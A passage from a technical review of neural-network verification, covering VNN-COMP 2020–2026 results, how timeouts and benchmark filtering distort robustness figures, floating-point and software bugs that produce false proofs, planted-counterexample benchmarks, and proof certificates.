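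Clipping also helped with control problems. In one test of whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days, but with complete clipping it finished in 29 hours. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also applies linear bounds and branch and bound to neural feedback systems, so researchers are now using methods refined on image classifiers in control, the field where reachability analysis began.

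Koller and colleagues developed a related refinement for zonotopes in CORA. Suppose an output of their tiny network is unsafe if y₁ is at least 1.5. Since y₁ is 1 + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂, this requires β₁ − β₂ to be at least 1. The inputs share the same factors, so the tool can apply this condition to them and discard those that don't meet it. It also uses the factors to choose an input to test. Setting β₁ to 1 and β₂ to −1 gives the largest possible y₁, so the tool runs that input through the real network and finds that y₁ is 2, which is a counterexample.

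This refinement reduced the average number of cases by about 60% on ACAS Xu and 65% on a benchmark for classifying sentences. It settled no additional ACAS Xu questions, because CORA already settled 99.5% of them, but it raised the share of sentence questions settled from 81% to 89%.

### Video, changed weights and proofs by sampling

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a version of NNV that also handles star sets whose centre and generators are videos, medical scans or graphs. They tested the video version on 10 clips of handwritten digits, each four frames long, and allowed every pixel in every frame to change by up to 3/255. NNV proved seven of the clips robust, in an average of about 36 seconds each, and returned "unknown" for the other three. Longer or larger videos need more generators, so the results may not hold for ordinary footage.

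Another extension keeps the picture fixed and changes the network's weights. Engineers often round weights to save memory, and faulty hardware can alter them. Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer of an MNIST network change by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits. For one layer, NNV proved that 69 of 100 pictures would keep the right label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Rounding a whole network changes every layer at once, which takes much more computation to check.

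For networks that are too large for sound analysis, NNV3 has a sampling mode. It runs the network on random inputs from the region, trains a simpler model to approximate the outputs, and uses further samples to measure how far the model's outputs can be from the network's. It then builds a set that should contain nearly all of the network's outputs. With 9,230 of these further samples, NNV3 guarantees with at least 99.9% confidence that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set.

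This guarantee is much weaker than a proof, because counterexamples can be very rare among random inputs. Suppose a picture fools the network only if ten particular pixel values are all in the upper half of their ranges. If the samples are spread evenly over the region, this happens in one of every 1,024 pictures, or just under 0.1%. The guarantee could hold even if the set left out all of those pictures, and a gradient attack might find one in a few steps.

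The sampling mode has the advantage that its running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, and no longer on the number of unstable ReLUs. Tumlin and colleagues used this mode of NNV3 to check three of the 72 benchmark properties, chosen at random, for TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in pictures. Each check took about two minutes and returned the verdict that the property held. Because the computed set may omit some real outputs, these verdicts are closer to the result of a careful statistical test than to verification.

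## Results under fixed time limits, 2020 to 2026

Sound verifiers can prove properties of some object detectors without sampling. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a small YOLO network and left the other six undecided. VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that began in 2020 to let developers compare verifiers on the same questions, under the same time limits and on machines of equal cost. It is a useful record of what verifiers can do with image classifiers, but its percentages are easy to misread because of how people choose the questions.

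### Instances, machines and points

The competition groups related instances (each a network, a property and a time limit) into benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. The CIFAR-100 benchmark allows 100 seconds for each of 200 pictures, or 5.6 hours in total. The 100-second limit therefore reflects the organisers' computing budget more than how long a proof ought to take.

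Developers choose between three types of Amazon machine that cost the same to rent. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, while the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 cores and a graphics processor. The organisers also time every tool on trivial networks and adjust its time limits for start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT.

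A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unfinished search earns nothing and a wrong verdict costs 150. The organisers then convert the points on each benchmark into a score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{this tool's points}}{\text{the best tool's points}}$$

α,β-CROWN earned 1,600 points on CIFAR-100 and so scored 100, although it left 40 pictures undecided. Bright, a newer tool from the University of Kent, earned 1,220 points and scored 76.2. Every benchmark counts equally, so the 18 questions about the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 have the same weight as the 1,080 questions about classifying sentences.

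*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* explains that the organisers dropped the time bonus that year, so an answer after 99 seconds now earns as many points as an answer after one. Developers must also fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. They can still use different settings for each benchmark, as NNV's developers do, but NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no such tuning. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

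### How pictures get into a benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, the larger of the competition's two parts. The seven included CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For CIFAR-100, the team drew pictures at random from the standard test set and removed those that plain CROWN could prove robust, because they were too easy. They kept a small share of pictures with counterexamples, about 18%, as a check on verifiers that report false proofs. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. In 2026 the tools found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 CIFAR-100 pictures and 39 of the 200 TinyImageNet pictures, or 18% of the 400 pictures.

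Because of this filtering, the percentage of benchmark pictures a verifier settles is not its success rate on ordinary test pictures. Suppose someone tests a network on 1,000 pictures. Plain CROWN proves 500 of them robust, an attack finds counterexamples for 300, and 200 remain. If a better verifier settles 150 of the remaining pictures, 95% of the 1,000 are settled. On a benchmark of only the 200 remaining pictures, the same verifier would settle 75%. The CIFAR-100 benchmark is closer to the second case, so the 80% that α,β-CROWN settled there probably understates how often it would succeed on ordinary test pictures. For the same reason, 127 proofs out of 200 does not mean a certified accuracy of 63.5%.

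The choice of networks matters too. Training for the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN's bounds, which may make these networks a better match for tools that calculate similar bounds. The same tools might therefore not do as well on networks that other people trained for other purposes, though this does not make the results wrong.

### Comparing one year with another

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. Reluplex timed out on most of Carlini and colleagues' searches on an ordinary network with only 72 hidden neurons. The two CIFAR-100 networks in the competition have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The comparison is loose because Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find the distance to the nearest counterexample, while the competition only requires an answer at one fixed radius, and because today's tools use graphics processors.

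Progress within the competition is harder to measure. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks first appeared in 2022, when CIFAR-100 had four networks. It now has only the two medium-sized ones, so a higher percentage in 2026 than in 2022 could come from better tools or from different networks. Hardware choices also changed. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA List, ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026, although the organisers offered the same three types of machine in both years.

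The 2025 experiments by Zhou and colleagues offer the closest comparison, since they also used 200 pictures from each collection and a limit of 100 seconds. Their strongest version of α,β-CROWN proved 131 CIFAR-100 pictures and 144 TinyImageNet pictures robust, compared with 127 and 139 for α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition. The pictures were probably not all the same, since Zhou and colleagues reported that at most 157 TinyImageNet pictures could be proved robust, while the 39 counterexamples known in 2026 imply a maximum of 161. Even so, there is no sign of a large gain on these two benchmarks in the past year. Ladner and colleagues propose scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

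Some older benchmarks have become too easy. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes old questions harder without changing what the network computes. It replaces stable ReLUs with unstable ones. For example, if the input z of a ReLU always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the ReLU is always active and its output is z. The network could compute the same value as

$$z = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - z)$$

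which has two ReLUs, both unstable. Li and Nguyen applied their method to questions from earlier competitions, including some on MNIST and CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck nevertheless settled all 120 questions in this benchmark in 2026, and NeuralSAT settled 108.

### The pixel-level results in 2026

The table gives the best result by any one tool on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Input values | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
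|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 178 of 200 | 139 | 39 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CORA's networks (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 | 25 | 127 |

VGG-16 is the largest network in this table, with 138 million parameters, yet it has a perfect result. Some of the questions are easier than its size suggests, because Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, included changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. VGG-16's first layer slides filters of 3 by 3 pixels across the picture, so one pixel can affect only 576 of the 3.2 million values in that layer. When only one pixel changes, almost every ReLU there stays as it was and the bounds remain tight. The published description does not say how many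 of the 18 questions involve changes to every value, or how large those changes are, so the result is weak evidence about VGG-16's robustness to changes across a whole picture.

Even these questions were too hard for some tools. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15 of the 18, and Vibecheck proved 16. NNV settled none, although its ImageStars had handled tiny regions of VGG-16's input space in 2020.

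The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, but no tool proved anything about them. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed this benchmark, which uses binarized networks. The weights and some intermediate values in these networks can only be −1 or 1, so they need little memory and energy, which makes them attractive for cars. The two more accurate networks recognise over 95% of German signs correctly. Sign units, which output only −1 or 1, are hard to bound tightly. If the input to a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01. A sign unit with the same input can output −1 or 1, and narrowing the input range does not help as long as it includes zero. The slope of a sign unit is also zero everywhere except at the jump, so an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow.

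α,β-CROWN still found 36 counterexamples, most of them within five seconds. Two took much longer, 246 and 316 seconds. Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT one. The benchmark uses five radii for each picture, from 1 to 15, and the order of the results suggests that most of the nine undecided questions are at the smallest radius, where counterexamples should be rarest. Some of those pictures may well be robust, but no tool could show it in the eight minutes allowed.

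### How the families of methods placed

With 24 benchmarks, the highest possible total in the regular track was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Main method | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | a mixture, including both of the above | 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with calculated bounds | 1,725.5 |
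| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,055.5 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | attack, then linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 |

Combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor has been the most successful approach, and Ladner and colleagues note that this was also true in 2025. The order below first place is less informative. In 2025 NeuralSAT came second, CORA fourth and NNV fifth. In 2026 NeuralSAT scored zero on two benchmarks because of penalties for wrong verdicts. Without those penalties, its correct answers would have put it ahead of PyRAT.

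NNV finished ahead of CORA mainly because it got results on more benchmarks. NNV settled at least one question on 19 benchmarks and averaged a score of about 60 on those, while CORA did so on 13 and averaged about 81. CORA does well on networks with few inputs. It also entered CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but settled no questions on either. NNV settled questions about 105 CIFAR-100 images and 90 TinyImageNet images. However, NNV has a sampling mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results don't show whether any of its verdicts came from that mode.

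Many techniques have also spread between the families. NeuralSAT uses the search method of SMT solvers, the family that includes Reluplex, and excludes any combination of cases it has found impossible. But it decides whether a combination is possible by calculating bounds, much as α,β-CROWN does. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not compete in 2026.

### A verifier written with Claude Code

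Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines linear bounds with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. They describe the solver as "maybe new".

Vibecheck reached 97% of the winner's total and received no penalties. On TinyImageNet, it settled one more image than α,β-CROWN, which a university team had developed over several years. An older tool from Bak's group, nnenum, which uses star sets, placed eleventh.

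Experts still played an important part in building Vibecheck. Bak had helped develop ImageStars and nnenum, and most of the methods that Vibecheck combines had been published years earlier. The result shows that specialists with a programming agent can now assemble a leading verifier quickly. It is weaker evidence about what an agent could do for someone who did not know which methods to combine or how to tell when a verifier was wrong.

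### What exhaustive search adds to a gradient attack

Comparing the elaborate tools with SuperSimple shows how much they gain from their additional methods. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that uses only a PGD attack and linear bounds, without splitting a question into cases. It also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

The table includes a benchmark of 60 questions about hard-to-verify networks, which Kaulen also proposed. A known counterexample is one that any tool found.

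| Benchmark | Known counterexamples | Found by SuperSimple | Most proofs by one tool | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 39 | 35 | 139 | 0 |
| Hard certified networks | 12 | 11 | 27 | 0 |

On these benchmarks, splitting questions into cases produced many proofs but hardly any counterexamples. SuperSimple found each of its CIFAR-100 counterexamples in less than 2.5 seconds. α,β-CROWN found each of its counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet in less than two seconds, while many of its proofs took 20 seconds or more, so the counterexamples almost certainly came from the attack it runs first. It found at least three of the four TinyImageNet counterexamples that SuperSimple missed, so a stronger attack was enough to find those.

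SuperSimple's lack of any proofs exaggerates the difference. The benchmark's designers had already removed the CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN can verify, and plain CROWN is the first proof method SuperSimple tries. Its second, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its bounds many times, which is slow without a graphics processor. On CORA's networks, where no such filter was applied, SuperSimple produced 21 proofs and 126 counterexamples, compared with 25 and 127 for α,β-CROWN.

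The 33 out of 33 is also less impressive than it looks. The benchmark's designers kept pictures that they knew had counterexamples, most likely because an attack had already found them, and a similar attack would naturally succeed too. A picture whose only counterexamples are hard for attacks to find would not have been in that group. It would have looked like an ordinary hard picture and could now be among the 40 that α,β-CROWN left undecided. On a separate benchmark, with counterexamples planted where attacks rarely search, SuperSimple found none.

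Across the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's 1,182. Each tool found 662 of these on the sentence benchmark. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple found 345 to α,β-CROWN's 520, or 66%. SuperSimple produced 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A simple attack can find most of the counterexamples in seconds, but proofs for hard images require the rest of a verifier's methods.

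### What timeouts do to a robustness figure

Kaulen's benchmark began with a larger experiment. He used certified training to produce six networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 did not finish, and these alone took about 832 hours, or nearly five weeks on one machine.

Certified accuracy counts every unfinished check as a failure. The true robust accuracy, the share of pictures that are correctly classified and really do have no counterexample within the radius, can be higher:

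$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{certified} + \text{timed out}$$

A misclassified picture is already a counterexample and needs no search, so all the timeouts occur on pictures that the network classifies correctly. The last column is the sum of the two percentages.

| Network and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
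|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At a radius of 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy almost six points higher than the wide one, but the wide network could still be the more robust of the two. The true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, so these checks establish only which network in each pair α,β-CROWN can more often prove robust in 1,000 seconds, not which is more robust.

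Some researchers leave out the timeouts. The wide network's figure then becomes 60.28 divided by 85.67, or 70.4%, and the standard network's becomes 70.7%. This shrinks the gap from almost six points to a third of a point, although the proofs and counterexamples are the same. The method assumes that the undecided pictures are robust about as often as the decided ones, which is doubtful because both the attack and the proof failed on them.

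A 14% timeout rate also affects how people design networks. A researcher who compares training methods by certified accuracy will tend to prefer networks that are easy to verify, even if another network is just as robust and more accurate on ordinary pictures. Kaulen is concerned that improvements in certified training have little practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time.

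### Whether longer limits help

More time helps with some images and hardly at all with others. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck finished all 139 of its proofs within 40 seconds, so the remaining minute of each search produced no more proofs. On CIFAR-100, only a handful of its 125 proofs took more than 50 seconds. This is roughly the pattern expected from branch and bound. If every case has to be split again, the number of cases doubles, so twice the time may allow only one more round of splitting.

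For each of the hard certified networks, Kaulen chose four pictures that α,β-CROWN had settled in under 100 seconds, three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that it had not settled within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, where the limits averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN took more than 180 seconds on several proofs, including one that took 518. All of these runs would have timed out under a 100-second limit.

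Together, the tools left 21 of the 60 questions unsettled. The running times suggest that the published results list the pictures in the order in which Kaulen grouped them. If so, the tools failed under the shorter limits to settle six pictures that α,β-CROWN had settled earlier with more time. They also used different attacks to find counterexamples for three of the 18 pictures that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. SuperSimple's plain attack found two of these counterexamples, in 31 and 10 seconds, and only Vibecheck found the third, in 4.2 seconds. Counting the 18 timeouts as probably robust would therefore have been wrong for at least three of them.

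A search can also waste time by checking cases in a poor order. Oliva, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, checks the most suspicious cases first and passes their scores up to the original question. That question's score becomes minus infinity once the tool has proved every case safe, and plus infinity once it has found a real counterexample. At a timeout the score is somewhere in between and indicates how suspicious the worst open case looks, not how close the search is to finishing. Zhang and colleagues warn that always following the most suspicious case can keep the search in one part of the tree while a counterexample lies in another.

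In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025), Kaulen, König and Hoos predict during a search whether it will finish within its time limit, and stop it early if they predict it won't. If a program could recognise each of the 2,994 unfinished searches after 100 seconds, their total running time would fall from 832 hours to 83.

Early stopping reduces the computing time for a large experiment but leaves the images it abandons undecided. A wrong prediction also stops a proof that would have succeeded, and the additional undecided image lowers the certified accuracy or widens the range of possible values. The method is most useful if researchers use the time saved to test other images or to try a different method on the ones they stopped. When publishing a figure, they should still report how many searches ended early, just as they should report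 how many timed out.

### Compared with the vision models in use

Most networks in the competition are small by current standards. The CIFAR-100 networks have fewer than four million parameters and process images of 32 by 32 pixels. The YOLO network processes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network. VGG-16 is large, but it dates from 2014.

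The difference is greatest for vision transformers, the type of network behind many current vision models. The two in the competition have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers in 2020 had 12 layers and 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many. The benchmark's designers also replaced the transformer's standard layer normalization with batch normalization, which is easier to verify because it is a fixed linear operation after training. Many vision models in current products are even larger, process images of much higher resolution and also handle text or video.

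The networks that verifiers handle best are also less accurate than good ordinary networks. The two small transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while good ordinary networks exceed 95%. Kaulen's TinyImageNet networks classify about 41% correctly. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from size, and part from training methods that make a network less sensitive to its input.

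Time is another obstacle, because each proof covers only one picture and those close to it. A camera recording 30 frames per second takes 3,000 pictures in the 100 seconds that the competition allows for checking one. With networks like these, developers therefore cannot check every frame as it arrives, and can at best verify a sample of pictures before they release a model.

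## Wrong verdicts and how they are caught, 2020 to 2026

Even when checking a single picture, a verifier that is sound in theory can return "robust" for a network that has a counterexample. One reason is that the mathematics usually assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. Another is that verifiers are large programs and contain bugs.

### What rounding does to a proof

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. For an addition,

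$$\text{computed}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le 2^{-24} \approx 0.00000006$$

A network performs millions of such operations, and the errors can accumulate. The order of the operations also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) may round differently. Two programs that run the same network on the same picture can therefore return slightly different scores.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single function, SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The computer cannot store 16.00000286, so it rounds the divisor up to 16.00000381, which makes the result too small. A proof in exact arithmetic that SoftSign never falls would therefore not hold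 for the program.

### Counterexamples to proved properties

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to contradict a complete verifier. They chose MIPVerify, the program by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake that searches with whole-number variables, and trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. For each picture, the method works as follows:

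1. Start from a test picture that MIPVerify has proved robust. Darken it by multiplying every pixel value by the same factor, and search for the point where the verdict changes. The aim is a picture that MIPVerify still proves robust, although it fails to prove one darker by a factor of only 0.0000001.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image within the radius that has almost the lowest margin. This margin is positive but very close to zero.
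3. Change small patches of that image by random amounts of up to 0.0000002 and run the real network. Keep each change that lowers the margin, and repeat for up to 1,000 rounds.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each collection, with five standard ways of computing a convolution, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. All 82 lay within the stated radius, even when measured in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic that MIPVerify's solver uses. They found counterexamples in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in eight of the 64 that used plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor. A proof can therefore be false for one program and possibly true for another that runs the same network.

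These pictures were deliberately extreme, since few photographs would have a lowest margin so close to zero by chance. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was also safer here. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures robust but none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds leave some room for rounding errors.

Someone who designs a network can build it so that rounding error makes the verifier's verdict wrong. Jia and Rinard built a network with two classes, one of which always scores 0.0000001. The other class's score comes from a ReLU whose input, in exact arithmetic, can reach zero but never exceed it, so CROWN certifies the label as stable. In rounded arithmetic, the input can rise slightly above zero, and Jia and Rinard found images that changed the label under all five ways of computing the convolution. Multiplying both scores by ten million and limiting them to between −2 and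 2 makes them look ordinary.

Large weights make rounding errors much bigger. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 16,777,216 to 1 and then subtracting it gives 0 instead of 1, because the next number after 16,777,216 that the computer can store is 16,777,218. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors to build networks whose real robustness was very different from what a complete verifier computed. They also used the method to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed. Making tiny changes to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected that others were possible.

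Jia and Rinard reject the precaution of proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. A network can magnify numerical error, and the margin between the two radii has no proven relation to the size of that error.

### A bug that two verifiers shared

Some false proofs come from errors other than rounding. In *SoundnessBench*, Xingjian Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found such an error in how the library auto_LiRPA handled average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its average. In the row 2, 4, 8, 6, blocks of two that lie side by side have averages of 3 and 7. If the block moves one place at a time, the averages are 3, 6 and 7. The library assumed that blocks always lie side by side. For networks where they don't, it calculated bounds that could be wrong and gave no warning.

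Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the auto_LiRPA library to calculate bounds. On networks with known counterexamples, each tool wrongly reported up to ten properties as proved, depending on how it split the queries. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed these errors, because their verdicts agreed. The library's developers fixed the bug in auto_LiRPA after receiving the test cases.

The same tests exposed 29 false proofs by the 2023 version of Marabou, on vision transformers and on a network with a curved activation function. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to Gurobi, an outside solver, but the exact cause remains unknown. On ordinary ReLU networks without average pooling, none of the tools produced a false proof, although the tests included 137 hidden counterexamples. The bugs were in less common operations, so they are a stronger reason to distrust results on new types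 of network than on standard ones.

### Checking a counterexample

A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it once. A proof covers every image in a region, so testing individual images cannot confirm it. In VNN-COMP, a tool that reports a false proof therefore usually loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample for the same problem.

Checking a counterexample also requires care because the check uses rounded arithmetic. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the property within the exact radius while another submitted a picture just outside it.

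In 2026 the submitted input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with fixed software versions. Suppose the property requires a positive margin. The result depends on the margin in this reference run:

- If it is −0.002, the counterexample is confirmed. The tool earns full points, and any tool that "proved" the property loses 150.
- If it is 0.00005, the input is a near miss, because it falls short by no more than 0.0001. The tool still earns full points, but the result does not count against anyone else's proof.
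- If it is 0.01, the counterexample is wrong and costs the tool 150 points.

The reference run is also inexact. If an image's margin falls below zero only through rounding, as in those that Jia and Rinard built, the image would count as a confirmed counterexample if the error appeared in that run. Another tool could then lose 150 points for a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues accept that their rule makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the software.

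One error cancels fifteen correct answers, so guessing raises a score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. But the penalty applies only to errors that are caught, and a false proof that nobody contradicts earns 10 points, the same as a valid one.

The organisers recorded 1,135 penalties in the regular track, but this total is a poor measure of false proofs because it includes missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received 955 of the penalties. Its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. Five of the 13 tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties.

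### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

SoundnessBench makes false proofs easier to catch by using questions whose answers its designers know. Zhou and colleagues could not simply use ordinary adversarial examples, because the gradient attack that most verifiers run first would find them before any proof began. They therefore trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks miss:

1. Create 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 values each, and give each one of two labels at random.
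2. For ten of them, choose a secret counterexample near a corner of the allowed region, by moving every value by at least 98% of the radius.
3. Train the network to give each secret input the wrong label, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.
4. At the same time, attack the network around all 20 inputs and train it to resist. Keep the results of the latest 300 rounds of attack in the training, because otherwise the network forgets how to resist the earlier ones.
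5. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks. Discard every secret counterexample that these attacks find.

The ten inputs without a planted counterexample prevent developers from assuming that every property is false. Across 26 networks, 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples survived. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network labels correctly, although the radii were 0.5 and 0.2. An attack would have to land in a very small region to find one.

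The competition adopted the idea with its own networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* notes that any proof a tool reported in 2025 was probably due to a bug, because every question had a counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 questions, and several tools agreed on proofs for 14 of them.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
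|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

SuperSimple found no counterexamples, which shows that they were hard to find with a plain gradient attack. α,β-CROWN found 45, most of them within 20 to 30 seconds. It settled six more questions than Vibecheck but finished behind it because of a single penalty. α,β-CROWN was probably penalised for an invalid counterexample of its own, since no tool had a confirmed answer to that question.

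NeuralSAT's eight penalties are harder to interpret. Other tools found valid counterexamples in all eight cases, so NeuralSAT was unsound if it reported that the property held in any of them. It may instead have reported violations without giving a valid counterexample, which would not show that it was unsound. The published results do not show which happened.

The planted answers did not directly determine the scores in 2026. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future. Until then, a tool that wrongly claims to prove there is no counterexample can avoid a penalty if no tool finds the planted one.

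### Two hundred proofs about vision transformers

The vision-transformer benchmark tests whether two small transformers keep their labels on 200 CIFAR-10 pictures within a perturbation radius of 1/255. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, reported proving all 200 properties. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, and Vibecheck proved 111.

The benchmark's designers had removed pictures for which a gradient attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample, and no tool found a counterexample in the competition. If some of ACT's proofs were false, no counterexample exposed them, and each still earned 10 points. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

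ACT's result warrants caution for several reasons. ACT took about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per picture, while α,β-CROWN left 77 pictures undecided after 100 seconds each. ACT was not generally ahead of the leading tools. On CIFAR-100, it proved 35 pictures robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. It also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Seven were on distribution-shift questions for which other tools found counterexamples. The other three were on ACAS Xu, and at least two of those were for reporting counterexamples to properties that other tools had proved, rather than for false proofs.

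In 2023 Marabou reported that it had proved every property in this benchmark, but the organisers later found its results unsound.

None of this shows that ACT was wrong. Because of the filter, many of the 200 pictures are probably robust, and α,β-CROWN's proofs support ACT's verdict on 123 of them. ACT may have a better method for these networks. It also includes a check that runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values inside it with the calculated bounds. A value outside its bounds would reveal a bug, though a clean result cannot rule one out.

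For most of the other 77 pictures, ACT's verdict is the only evidence of a proof. A useful next test would be to run ACT on the two transformers that Zhou and colleagues have built with ten deliberately hidden counterexamples each. A false proof would show that ACT is unsound on at least some transformers, while a clean result would make its 200 proofs more credible without confirming them.

### Proofs that a second program can check

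A verifier can also record the reasons for its verdict in a proof certificate, which a much simpler program can check. For the small network with 1.5, the certificate could consist of the two cases from the Reluplex example, which show that a + b is at most 1 whether a is active or inactive.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, so the verifier's own rounding errors no longer matter. This works for larger networks because of a result called Farkas' lemma. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the constraints are linear and can be written as Az ≤ d. If they have no solution, there is always a list of multipliers y that proves it:

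$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^{\top}A = 0, \qquad y^{\top}d < 0$$

Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives "0 is at most a negative number", which is impossible. Finding the numbers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Isac and colleagues added proof certificates to Marabou in 2022. They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks and produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra computation. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method for generating and checking proofs.

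A certificate must account for every case the verifier discarded, and a hard question can have millions of them. Each shortcut in the verifier also needs a matching rule in the checker. Zhou and colleagues add that each existing method of this kind works only with a particular verifier, so it cannot be used to test others. Ladner and colleagues list requiring certificates for proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

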